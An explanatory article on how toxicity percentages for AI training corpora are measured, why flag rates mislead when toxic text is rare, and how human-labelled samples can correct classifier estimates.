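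In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) analysed 540,000 labelled tweets from the same day. This time they counted only tweets that Twitter's own policy defined as hateful, which averaged 0.29% of tweets across the eight languages. Perspective's average precision ranged from 2% for Turkish to 31% for French, with English at 11%. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model that newer ones have since replaced, found most of the hateful tweets only by wrongly flagging a great many others.

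The classifiers were better at ranking tweets than at sorting them into two groups. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. But if a researcher set the cut-off there, the flag rate would be about eleven times the true share of hateful tweets, and only about one flagged tweet in twenty would be hateful.

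## From flagged sentences to a percentage of documents

A tweet is short enough to classify as a whole, so each mistake produces one wrong flag. Web pages are longer, and Elazar and colleagues ran their classifier on each sentence separately, counting a document as toxic if it flagged any of them. An average page in C4 has about twenty sentences, so the classifier had about twenty chances to flag it by mistake.

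### How small errors add up

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless sentences, and its mistakes are independent of each other. It passes one harmless sentence with probability 1 − *f*, and it passes all *n* sentences of a harmless document with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance that it flags the document is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With *f* at 0.3% and *n* at 20, this comes to 5.8%. C4's documents average 421 tokens, or about 20 sentences of 21 tokens each. A classifier that misjudged 3 in every 1,000 harmless sentences would flag almost exactly the published 5.75% of C4, even if the corpus contained no toxic text. Mendu and colleagues did find toxic text in C4, but the 5.75% alone doesn't prove it is there.

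The formula also limits how often the classifier can wrongly flag harmless sentences. On online comments, profanity-check wrongly flagged about 3.6% of harmless texts. At that rate per sentence, it would flag 52% of harmless pages with 20 sentences. It flagged only 5.75% of pages in C4, so it must wrongly flag a much smaller share of C4's sentences, unless most of its mistakes are on a small number of pages.

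Counting a document as toxic if any of its sentences is flagged raises recall as well as the false-positive rate. A classifier that detects only half of all toxic sentences will still flag 97% of the pages that contain five of them.

The table tests the formula on all ten corpora. It uses average document lengths calculated from the study's token and document totals, with an assumed 21 tokens per sentence and each image caption counted as one sentence. The predicted figures are based on the assumption that the classifier flags 0.3% of sentences in every corpus. The last column gives the share of sentences the classifier would have to flag, rightly or wrongly, to produce the published figure.

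| Corpus | Average tokens | Sentences | Predicted share of documents | Published share | Sentence share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 13 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.09% | 1.09% |
| C4 | 421 | 20 | 5.8% | 5.75% | 0.30% |
| mC4-en | 688 | 33 | 9.4% | 6.09% | 0.19% |
| OpenWebText | 970 | 46 | 12.9% | 16.47% | 0.39% |
| RedPajama | 1,100 | 52 | 14.5% | 10.3% | 0.21% |
| OSCAR | 1,103 | 53 | 14.7% | 9.58% | 0.19% |
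| The Pile | 1,357 | 65 | 17.7% | 8.27% | 0.13% |
| The Stack | 2,801 | 133 | 32.9% | 1.16% | 0.01% |
| S2ORC | 5,325 | 254 | 53.4% | 10.52% | 0.04% |
| peS2o | 5,341 | 254 | 53.4% | 9.56% | 0.04% |

The predictions are roughly the right size for the corpora made up only of web pages, but far too high for papers and code. OSCAR's longer documents alone would be enough to explain why the classifier flagged more of it than of C4.

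Part of this failure comes from using averages. A few enormous documents raise a corpus's average length but add little to the number of documents the classifier can flag. This could matter a great deal for The Pile, but it matters less for peS2o, whose median paper, at 4,582 tokens, is nearly as long as the average one. Half of the papers are at least that long, and if 0.3% of sentences were flagged, each of those papers would have at least a 48% chance of being flagged. The classifier would then have flagged at least 24% of peS2o, but it flagged 9.56%.

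So the classifier probably flags a smaller share of sentences in papers than on web pages. A likely reason is that profanity-check ignores words that were rare in its training tweets and comments, which must include much technical vocabulary. Its flags may also be concentrated in a few documents. A paper about depictions of hell could contain dozens of flagged sentences but would still count as only one document. For The Stack, the sentence count is little more than a guess, because full stops in computer code don't mark the ends of sentences.

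Correcting all ten figures would therefore require measuring the error rate separately for each kind of text.

### Averaging lines and scoring whole documents

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, describes a much more lenient rule. Meta's team took HateBERT, a transformer classifier, and trained it further on a dataset of hateful statements about different groups. They then used it to score each line of a document and averaged the scores. In a random tenth of the English training data, about 0.2% of documents averaged 0.5 or more, which the report describes as a small amount of toxicity.

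If a 20-line page has one vicious line that scores 0.95 and the other lines score 0.02 each, the average is 0.07, so the page counts as harmless. Under Elazar and colleagues' rule, it would count as toxic. For the average to reach 0.5, about half of the lines would have to score close to 1. Averaging removes nearly all accidental flags, but it also misses a hateful paragraph in a long article. Comparing the 0.2% for Meta's corpus with the 5.75% for C4 therefore gives almost no information about which is cleaner.

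A third option is to give the whole document a single score. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that Perspective gave 0.6% of C4's documents, or about 2.2 million, a score of 0.5 or more. Gehman and colleagues had found 2.1% for OpenWebText with the same classifier and cut-off.

| Corpus | Perspective, whole document | Profanity-check, any sentence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
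| C4 | 0.6% | 5.75% | 10 |
| OpenWebText | 2.1% | 16.47% | 8 |

The two approaches give estimates of the amount of toxic text that differ by a factor of eight to ten, but in both, OpenWebText is about three times as toxic as C4. Some of this agreement may be luck, because OpenWebText's documents are more than twice as long, so the any-sentence rule would flag more of them even if their sentences were no more toxic. Still, the comparison between two similar corpora seems to depend much less on the method than either percentage does.

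Language models are usually trained on fixed-length pieces of text, which may hold only part of a document. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) therefore splits its corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scores each one, because a score for the whole document would be inaccurate for its parts. In one experiment, the researchers replaced every sample that scored above 0.5, or 4.14% of the data, with non-toxic samples. Under this method, one toxic passage in a 20,000-token document makes only one of its ten samples count as toxic.

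### Rare toxicity and common errors

Whatever rule turns sentences into documents, the result is an instrument with some recall and some false-positive rate for whole documents. These two rates and the prevalence determine the flag rate:

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

The left-hand product is the share of documents that are toxic and flagged, and the right-hand product is the share that are harmless but flagged. When toxic documents are rare, most of the flagged documents can easily be harmless.

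Suppose that 1% of C4's documents are toxic, and that the classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Even a classifier that wrongly flags only about one in every 390 harmless sentences would wrongly flag 5% of harmless 20-sentence documents. Suppose also that the word list finds only 1% of the toxic documents and never flags a harmless one. The table applies these rates to C4's 365 million documents.

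| | Classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic documents flagged | 2.9 million | 36,500 |
| Harmless documents flagged | 18.1 million | 0 |
| All documents flagged | 21 million | 36,500 |
| Flag rate | 5.75% | 0.01% |
| Precision | 14% | 100% |

A single corpus with a fixed true prevalence yields both published figures. The classifier's figure is nearly six times the true prevalence, and the word list's is about a hundredth of it.

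These error rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for C4. A recall of 1% would be terrible for a word list on ordinary web pages, but it is believable here because a similar list had already deleted most of the pages this one could find.

Other rates fit the published figures equally well. If 6% of C4 were toxic, a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.37% would also flag 5.75%, and 94% of its flags would be correct. The word list's recall would then be about 0.17%.

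The equation also shows why flag rates respond so weakly to differences in prevalence. With the classifier in the example, a corpus with no toxic documents has a flag rate of 5%. At a prevalence of 1% the flag rate is 5.75%, and at 2% it is 6.5%. A reader who saw only the flag rates would think the corpus at 2% slightly worse than the one at 1%, although its prevalence is twice as high.

Document length can have a much larger effect. If documents had 60 sentences instead of 20, the classifier's false-positive rate would rise from 5% to about 14%. At a prevalence of 1%, the flag rate would then be about 15%, even if recall did not improve.

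A classifier and a word list can also agree because both wrongly flag harmless documents at the same rate. If 1% of a corpus is toxic and each method flags 7% of the harmless documents, each will flag between 6.9% and 7.9% of the corpus, whether it catches all of the toxic documents or none. The published shares for The Pile, 8.27% and 7.67%, are also within one percentage point of each other, so their closeness is weak evidence that either is right.

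### Choosing a cut-off

For any tool that scores text for toxicity, the cut-off determines both how much toxic text is missed and how much non-toxic text is wrongly flagged. Lowering the cut-off catches more toxic text but also produces more false alarms, so the flag rate rises or stays the same.

Researchers have used very different cut-offs even with Perspective alone. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Perspective's documentation recommends anything from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the user's goals. The researchers filtered their own data at five cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.95. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* describes filtering at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and notes that 0.7 to 0.9 would be advisable for content moderation. A document that scores 0.25 would count as toxic at every cut-off used for filtering in the second paper but at none used in the first.

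*Dolma*, the paper describing the three-trillion-token English corpus of the same name, reports the effect of two extreme choices. It uses two classifiers trained on Jigsaw's labelled Wikipedia comments with fastText, a simple, fast tool that here worked from words and pairs of neighbouring words. The "hate" classifier was trained to flag comments with any toxic label, except those labelled only as obscene. The "NSFW" classifier was trained to flag obscene comments. Despite its name, it is meant to catch toxic comments about sexual or obscene subjects, not sexual content in general.

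The builders ran both classifiers on each sentence of their web pages and deleted only the sentences that scored above a cut-off. The filters removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the content at a cut-off of 0.4, and between 29.1% and 34.9% at 0.0004.

Small test models generally did better on standard tasks after training on the more strictly filtered text, but the builders chose the 0.4 threshold because the stricter filter would have left them with too few tokens. What they counted as toxic therefore depended partly on how much text they needed.

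Dolma's datasheet, a structured description of the corpus, gives a different figure for the same cut-off. It reports that the toxicity filter tagged 1.01% of the data for removal. The two figures may refer to different units or different stages of the pipeline. They would be consistent if, for example, about 6% of pages lost at least one sentence but the filter removed only 1% of the text. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear what either figure is a percentage of.

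Most of the scores lie close to 0 or 1, so the builders conclude that any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9 would have much the same effect. The flagged share still jumps at a cut-off of 0.0004, because the peak near 0 includes many sentences with tiny scores above that level. Roughly a quarter of the content evidently scored between 0.0004 and 0.4, probably most of it near the bottom of that range.

The builders also checked whether their classifier treats varieties of English differently. They took comments from Reddit communities devoted to particular places, kept the countries with more than 50,000 comments, and compared the shares marked as toxic. At every cut-off, the shares for any two places differed by less than 5%, which they interpret as little or no bias.

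That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. If "5%" means percentage points, the classifier could flag 3% of one country's comments and 7% of another's and still pass, although it would be more than twice as likely to flag a comment from the second. The test also assumes that people in a country's community live there and that every community is equally toxic. Because it compares countries, it can't show how the classifier treats African American English within the United States.

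### Cut-offs that fix the percentage

Some projects choose a percentage first and then find the cut-off that produces it. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data for Apertus in nine languages by removing the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained their classifiers mainly on the labels behind Celadon, the classifier for historical text. For Chinese, they added comments labelled for sexism. Arnett and colleagues count a passage as toxic only if its grades in five categories add up to 7 or more. That threshold left Hernández-Cano and colleagues with too few toxic examples, so they counted every total above 0. A passage with the same label, such as a single mild grade for violence, can therefore be toxic under their rule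 but not under Arnett and colleagues' rule.

They then discarded harmless examples until half of the training set in each language was toxic. Toxic text is much rarer on web pages, so a classifier trained on this set will tend to score them too high. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 could therefore flag far too many documents. Removing the top-scoring 5% avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

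A fixed share doesn't account for differences in toxicity between languages, though. If 10 of every 1,000 documents in one language are toxic, the filter removes 50, at least 40 of which are harmless. If 100 of every 1,000 are toxic in another language, it still removes 50 and leaves at least 50 toxic documents. The team nevertheless labels the top 5% in every language "High-Risk" in its chart of the scores.

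Each language has its own classifier, trained on its own examples, so a score of 0.6 in Polish may not mean the same as 0.6 in French. A language with a higher cut-off score at its 95th percentile therefore doesn't necessarily have more toxic text.

The 5% also isn't the share of Apertus's training data that the filter removed, because the team exempted code, mathematics and two collections of educational web pages, which they regarded as already filtered. They also didn't filter languages outside the nine for toxicity.

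Fixing the share makes sense when the aim is to compare classifiers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes experiments that remove medical text from training data so that models learn less about medicine. The researchers chose cut-offs so that every classifier marked exactly 20% of the tokens. The models trained on the filtered data could then differ because of which tokens each classifier picked, but not because one was stricter than another.

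### Documents, sentences or tokens

In the same experiments, the percentage of documents that could truthfully be called medical depended heavily on the unit classified and the threshold used. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, and in 37%, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. A document-level classifier labeled 18% of the documents medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine.

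Toxicity percentages have the same problem, and the choice of unit can reverse a ranking. The next table shows both the share of documents that contain a possibly offensive term from Elazar and colleagues' word list and the number of such terms per million tokens.

| Corpus | Documents with a match | Matches per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| peS2o | 17.0% | 136 |
| S2ORC | 16.55% | 136 |
| OpenWebText | 13.8% | 477 |
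| OSCAR | 8.97% | 514 |
| RedPajama | 7.88% | 291 |
| The Pile | 7.67% | 312 |
| The Stack | 1.85% | 59 |
| LAION-2B-en | 0.89% | 946 |
| mC4-en | 0.15% | 14 |
| C4 | 0.01% | 1 |

The image captions in LAION-2B-en rank eighth by the percentage of documents with an offensive term, but first by offensive terms per token. Their rate per token is about seven times that of the papers in peS2o, which rank first by documents. A caption averages 13 tokens, so many captions would contain no offensive term even if such terms were common in the corpus.

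Cutting the papers into caption-sized pieces would lower their share of matching documents from 17% to at most 0.17%. Joining captions at random into documents as long as the papers, about 418 captions each, would raise the captions' share from 0.89% to about 98%. C4 and mC4-en rank lowest by either measure because the blocklists left few listed words for the program to find.

The classifier's results change in the same way. It flagged a smaller share of documents in LAION-2B-en than in any of the other nine corpora. But if most captions are single sentences, it flagged about 1% of the sentences in that corpus, a higher share than the earlier formula implies for any other corpus.

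When a filter deletes pages, how much it removes also depends on the unit counted. The C4 blocklist removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens.

Studies that count sentences tend to report small numbers. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared filters for harmful text and found that all of the classifiers and one of the word lists each removed less than 1% of sentences. This is compatible with the figure of 5.75% of documents, because the share of documents affected depends on how the flagged sentences are distributed. If every document had 20 sentences, a filter that flagged 1% of all sentences could affect as few as 1% of documents, by flagging every sentence in them, or as many as 20%, by flagging one sentence in each.

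*The Pile* (2021) reports the share of English words in its corpus that Zhou's profanity library flagged. The library scores a single word using only that word's weight and a constant, so it works exactly like a word list. The paper also reports a count for whole sentences, which give the library more context. The analysis covers only English because the library flags the German article "die" wherever it appears. By the word count, most parts of The Pile were less profane than the part taken from Common Crawl. Neither count can be converted into Elazar and colleagues' 8.27% of documents without knowing how the flagged words and sentences are spread across the corpus.

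Repeated documents also affect the denominator. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, and more than 60% of those in The Pile, have exactly the same text as another document. OSCAR's most repeated text, a notice telling visitors to register before logging in, appears 1.8 million times. Each copy counts as a harmless document and slightly lowers the toxic percentage, while copies of a toxic page would raise it. Counting every copy is reasonable if developers train on all of them, but the percentage could be quite different after deduplication.

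The best unit depends on what the figure is for. A developer who plans to delete whole pages needs the share of documents that would be removed and the share of tokens they contain. Someone interested in what a model is trained on would do better with the share of tokens, because a long document makes up more of the training data than a caption does. That share should include every token in the toxic passages. Matches per million tokens count only the listed words, so a long racist essay and a one-line insult would get the same weight if each contained one slur.

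Smaller units aren't always more accurate, however. Each sentence on a page promoting a fake cancer cure may look harmless alone, and a reader may need the whole page to recognise what is being recommended. For such harms, it is better to start by judging the whole document, even if the result is then weighted by length.

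## Agreement between classifiers and correction with human labels

Most published toxicity percentages come from running one instrument once. A second run or a different instrument might give a different number. Reliability is how consistent these results are. It is separate from validity, which is whether the instrument measures toxicity. A word list is perfectly reliable across runs, since it always gives the same count for the same text, but most of the scientific papers it flags in peS2o are probably harmless.

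### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is misleading when toxic text is rare. Suppose two classifiers each flag 50 of 1,000 pages and have 20 flagged pages in common. They agree on those 20 pages and on the 920 that neither flags, which is 94% of the total. But a program that never flagged anything would agree with either classifier on 95% of the pages.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If *a* is the share of pages on which two instruments agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each one flags, then

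κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

In the example, *c* is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905, so kappa is 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The program that never flags anything has a kappa of 0.

Kappa also depends on how common toxic text is. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% has a kappa of 0.75 with human labels if half of the pages are toxic, but only 0.22 if 1% are. A classifier that does well on a balanced test set can therefore have a low kappa on web text.

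Two flag rates alone don't determine kappa, which also depends on how many documents both methods flag. On OSCAR, Elazar and colleagues' classifier flags 9.58% of documents and their word list flags 8.97%, so kappa could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.96. On C4, the classifier flags 5.75% and the word list 0.01%, so kappa can't exceed about 0.003 even if the classifier caught every document that the list flagged.

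### Perspective's changing scores

Some instruments give different results when rerun on the same text. Gehman and colleagues built the RealToxicityPrompts dataset from about 100,000 sentences in OpenWebText, taking 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They split each sentence in two so that researchers could ask a language model to continue the first part, the prompt.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same texts with Perspective in February 2023, more than two years after the original scoring. Jigsaw had retrained the model in the meantime, and the number of toxic prompts (those scoring above 0.5) fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The paper reports a 49% reduction, although its own counts give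 46%.

Part of the fall probably comes from how Gehman and colleagues chose the sentences. High scores are rare in OpenWebText, but a quarter of their dataset consists of sentences that the old version scored at 0.75 or more. Some of those scores must have been mistakes. A new version that was just as strict but made different mistakes would have scored many of these sentences lower. The toxic share of OpenWebText as a whole may therefore have fallen by much less than half.

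But scores also fell for text that nobody had selected by score. HELM, a public benchmark for language models, has each model continue 1,000 of the prompts five times. Its main toxicity measure is the share of continuations that Perspective marks as toxic. HELM kept the scores from when each model joined, so when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations of all 37 models in April 2023, the figures for 13 models changed. This caused 24 changes of rank, although HELM was only about six months old. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic, because its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another, text-davinci-002, dropped three places even though its figure stayed at 10.1%.

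Perspective's maintainers announced updates on a public mailing list but warned that they could not announce every change. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the differences they saw.

Comparisons between corpora have the same weakness. The Perspective figures of 2.1% for OpenWebText and 0.6% for C4 come from papers published in 2020 and 2021, so different versions of the model may have produced them. Some of the apparent difference between the corpora could come from differences between the versions.

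### Perspective's closure and the archive of its scores

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay in service until 31 December 2026, and the company will not directly help users move to another tool. After that date, nobody outside the company will be able to use Perspective to repeat earlier measurements or measure a new corpus.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen are critiques. Of the rest, 83 use Perspective as a baseline for judging other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion, and 29 to filter pretraining data.

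The team has also published an archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. A researcher could run a new classifier on the same texts and find the cut-off at which it flags about as much text as Perspective does at a given cut-off. The archive contains each text's record number and scores but not the text itself, which users must get from the original dataset, and some social media posts may no longer be available. The archive is also far too small to cover a corpus such as C4, which has 365 million documents.

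Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new projects use models with downloadable, clearly versioned weights. Moving to another company's online service could recreate the old problem. For example, OpenAI's moderation service offers its classifier under a name that always points to the latest version, so the model behind it may change. A downloaded copy of profanity-check will give a page the same score in ten years as it does today, but that consistency doesn't make the score more valid.

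### Agreement between rival classifiers

*Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer et al., 2026) compared four classifiers on chatbot replies and found that they agreed very little. Five language models wrote the replies in answer to questions from four safety benchmarks, and every classifier judged every reply. The classifiers were a model trained to detect implicit hate speech, a model that checks whether a chatbot refused to answer, a model that checks whether it carried out a harmful request, and Perspective.

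Six pairs of classifiers on four benchmarks give 24 kappa values, 22 of them below 0.20. The two highest are 0.384, between the refusal checker and the harmful-request checker, and 0.331, between Perspective and the hate speech model. Gugg and colleagues suspect that even these two values reflect similar training data or designs more than a real consensus about what is harmful.

The low kappa values suggest that these classifiers don't share a definition of "harmful", but they don't show that any classifier does its own task badly. For example, a polite explanation of how to defraud a pensioner carries out a harmful request but isn't rude, so the harmful-request checker should flag it and Perspective should not. Large differences in how often the classifiers flag replies may also lower kappa, as they do on C4. The study also tested chatbot replies, which are a different kind of text from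 web pages.

High agreement isn't proof of validity either, because classifiers trained on similar labels, such as Perspective and NVIDIA's, can share the same mistakes.

### Language models and the word "you"

Large language models are the most likely replacement for Perspective, and they can be very consistent. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, label the same news comments twice. Only 2.4% of the labels changed between runs, a kappa of 0.93. The model's kappa with human labels on the same comments was about 0.24, compared with 0.43 for a single human rater measured against the majority of the others.

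The human labels come from Civil Comments, an archive of comments on news articles. Several people rated each comment, and a comment counts as toxic if at least half of them called it toxic or very toxic. By that rule, 7.6% of 1.25 million comments are toxic. Haiku, given the same question and definitions, flagged 22%. Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model, flagged 57%.

Most of Haiku's flags are wrong by the raters' standard. On a sample of about 60,000 comments, it flagged 65% of those the raters called toxic and 19% of those they didn't, which implies a precision of about 22%.

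Many of the false alarms depend on the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of the harmless comments that contained no form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater's rate rose only from 6% to 10%. In one pair of test sentences, Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

Yue and Vance tested whether the word "you" itself causes Haiku to flag replies. When a fixed rule replaced "you" with "they" in clearly harmless replies deep in a thread, the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Replacing "they" with "you" in other harmless replies raised the flagged share from 9.8% to 14.6%.

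Making a model stricter doesn't remove the problem. The table covers the sample of 60,000 comments, 7.5% of which raters called toxic. The first two rows use each model's own yes-or-no output. The other rows use a cut-off at which the model flags about as many comments as the raters did. The last column shows how many times as often the model flags harmless comments with four or more forms of "you" as harmless comments with none.

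| Model | Comments flagged | Kappa with human labels | Effect of "you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, own judgement | 22.3% | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet, own judgement | 27.1% | 0.23 | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku, matched | 7.5% | 0.31 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet, matched | 7.5% | 0.33 | 4.3 |
| Llama | 7.5% | 0.30 | 5.0 |
| Granite | 7.5% | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Gemma | 7.5% | 0.26 | 3.6 |
| OLMo-2 | 7.5% | 0.24 | 4.0 |
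| Qwen | 7.4% | 0.21 | 3.3 |

After matching, each model reports almost exactly the right percentage of toxic comments and still picks many of the wrong ones.

The human labels also have faults. No rater called the comment "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, though most people would take it as an insult. Haiku flagged it, perhaps correctly. But missed insults can't easily explain the whole pattern. Among harmless comments in which no rater saw even a hint of insult, threat or similar content, Haiku's flag rate still rose from 8% to 43% as the number of "you"s increased.

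The errors matter most in comparisons, because some kinds of comments use "you" more than others. Replies deep in a thread, for example, address other people more often than opening comments do. Toxicity falls slightly with depth in the raters' labels, by 0.12 percentage points per level, but rises by 0.93 in Haiku's. Adding a line to Haiku's prompt saying that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made this false rise larger. A high kappa would not rule out such an error. Yue and Vance prove that labels with a kappa of 0.9 and the right flag rate could still show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

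This bias was found in comments and may not carry over to web pages. In conversations between people and chatbots, where most turns address the other party, a "you" did not make Haiku more likely to flag a harmless turn. If the bias does carry over, a corpus full of recipes, adverts and help pages, which often address the reader, could look more toxic than an encyclopedia just because it uses "you" more often.

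### Solving for the true share

If researchers know how often an instrument errs, they can work backwards from its flag rate to the prevalence. Rearranging the equation that links the two gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it for imperfect medical tests. With Haiku's figures for the sample of news comments, it gives (22.3 − 18.8) / (65.0 − 18.8), or 7.6%, close to the raters' 7.5%. The match only confirms the algebra, because the error rates came from the same comments.

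When toxic text is rare, small errors in the estimator's inputs can change its result a lot. The next table shows the estimates for the classifier's flag rate of 5.75% on C4, assuming a recall of 80%.

| False-positive rate | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 5.5% | 0.3% |
| 5.75% | 0% |
| 6% | −0.3% |

A change of 1.5 percentage points in the false-positive rate changes the estimated prevalence sevenfold, and a rate of 6% gives an impossible estimate. Recall matters much less. With a false-positive rate of 5%, raising recall from 60% to 95% lowers the estimated prevalence from 1.4% to 0.8%.

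Measuring the false-positive rate precisely enough takes a lot of labelling. If people checked 1,000 harmless pages and the classifier had flagged 50 of them, the rate would be 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points, and the prevalence of toxic pages could be anything from zero to about 2.8%. To estimate prevalence to within a third of a percentage point, people would have to check roughly 29,000 harmless pages. They could get the same precision without the classifier by reading about 3,500 random pages and counting the toxic ones.

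The error rates must also be measured on the corpus under study. Suppose 2% of the pages in each of two corpora are toxic, and the classifier's recall is 80% in both, but its false-positive rate is 3% in the first and 5% in the second. It flags 4.5% of the first corpus and 6.5% of the second. A researcher who corrects both figures with an average false-positive rate of 4% will get prevalences of 0.7% and 3.3%. Although the true prevalences are equal, the second corpus's estimate is 1.4 times the first's before the correction and 4.6 times after it.

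Yue and Vance found the same effect in the news comments. Correcting for Haiku's overall error rates more than doubled the false rise in toxicity with depth, from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. Although the correction removes errors that are uniform across the data, it magnifies errors that vary within it.

### What the ten-corpus study corrected

Elazar and colleagues corrected their counts of personal data by multiplying the number of matches by the precision they measured by hand. This cut the count of phone numbers from 21.4 million to 19.7 million in C4, and from 505 million to 45 million in The Stack.

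Multiplying a count by precision corrects for false alarms but not for missed cases, and the researchers say they could not easily estimate recall. Some checks were also very small. The estimate of 1.5 million phone numbers in S2ORC, a corpus of scientific papers, is based on a single checked example.

They report no such adjustment for toxicity, so the percentages for all ten corpora are raw flag rates.

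### Correcting with a random sample

A safer method starts with people labelling a random sample of the corpus. If 55 of 5,000 random pages are toxic, the estimate is 1.1%. The classifier can then sharpen this estimate, because it has scored every page in the corpus. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. For a prevalence, the calculation is

estimate = toxic share of sample + λ × (flag rate of corpus − flag rate of sample),

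where λ (lambda) sets how much weight the classifier gets.

If the classifier flags 5.75% of the corpus but 5.80% of the sample, the sample probably contains slightly too many toxic pages, so the formula lowers the estimate. In the basic version, where λ is 1, the result is 1.05%. Even a very bad classifier can't bias the estimate, because a random sample has the same flag rate as the corpus on average, so the adjustment averages out to zero.

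A bad classifier can make the estimate less precise, though. With a recall of 80%, a false-positive rate of 5% and a prevalence of 1%, the basic version has about five times the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone. A refined version, PPI++, chooses the weight λ that gives the most precise result, which here is about 0.14. Because most of this classifier's flags are wrong, it still saves very little human work, with a benefit equivalent to labelling about 11% more pages.

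Design-based supervised learning trains a model to predict the human label from information such as the scores of different classifiers and the length of the text. It then corrects those predictions with human labels for texts that the researchers selected with known probabilities.

Both methods often use a sample in which every text has the same chance of selection. Yue and Vance propose a method called Threadsafe, which concentrates human effort where it helps most:

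1. Several classifiers score every comment.
2. People label a small first sample.
3. A model learns from these labels to predict how people would label the rest.
4. In four rounds, the program picks more comments for people to label, favouring those that could change the answer most and those that the model finds hardest to predict. The model learns from the new labels after each round.
5. The final estimate adds up the model's predictions and corrects them with the human labels. A comment that had a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts for 100 comments in the correction.

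In simulations on comments that people had already labelled, Threadsafe's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time with as few as 250 labels. PPI++'s intervals contained it only 55% of the time for some combinations of labeler, dataset and question, because a small uniform sample often misses the few comments that most affect the estimate. About 1,000 labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise. Yue and Vance designed Threadsafe for patterns within discussions, but its intervals for overall prevalence were just as reliable.

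### Bounds without a random sample

Researchers who can't label a sample of their corpus may still be able to narrow the range of possible prevalence. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) study how to estimate prevalence from the labels of several language models that may all make the same mistakes. Without outside evidence of the labels' accuracy, any prevalence from 0% to 100% fits the data, because the labels might be unrelated to the truth. Using more models, or prompting one model many times, doesn't narrow this range.

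Evidence of a minimum accuracy does help. If recall is at least *a* and the false-positive rate is at most *f*, then

(flag rate − *f*) / (1 − *f*) ≤ prevalence ≤ flag rate / *a*.

The upper bound is the estimate for an instrument that misses as much toxic text as it plausibly could and raises no false alarms. The lower bound is the estimate for one that misses nothing and raises as many false alarms as it plausibly could, and it is set to zero if the formula gives a negative number.

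Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 chatbot responses, of which experts had judged 65% toxic. Using cautious accuracy figures for three older language models, they found that the toxic share must lie between 46.8% and 74.4%. When they kept only the number of models that flagged each response, and not which ones, the range widened to between 30.8% and 78.8%. GPT-4 was much more accurate than Claude 2, so its flags deserve more weight, but a count of flags doesn't record which model made them.

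The bounds are much less useful when toxicity is rare. C4's flag rate is 5.75%. If the classifier's recall were at least 70% and its false-positive rate at most 5%, the prevalence would be between 0.8% and 8.2%. If the false-positive rate could be as high as 5.75%, the lower bound would be zero.

### An audit of a web corpus

A sound audit would combine a classifier's scores for every page with human labels for a carefully chosen sample. Before anyone reads a page, the auditors need to write a detailed definition of toxicity, choose the unit to count, and decide whether duplicates count separately. They also need to pick a classifier with fixed, downloadable weights and record its version and cut-off.

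They should then sample flagged and unflagged pages separately. Suppose the classifier flags 5.75% of the corpus, and people label 1,500 flagged pages and 3,500 others without knowing which are which. The results might look like this:

| | Share of corpus | Pages labelled | Toxic pages found | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5.75% | 1,500 | 209 | 13.9% |
| Not flagged | 94.25% | 3,500 | 7 | 0.2% |

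Weighting each group's toxic share by the group's share of the corpus gives a prevalence of 0.80% + 0.19% = 0.99%, with a margin of error of about 0.17 percentage points. Labelling 5,000 randomly chosen pages would give a margin of about 0.27 points, and reducing that to 0.17 would take more than 12,000 random pages.

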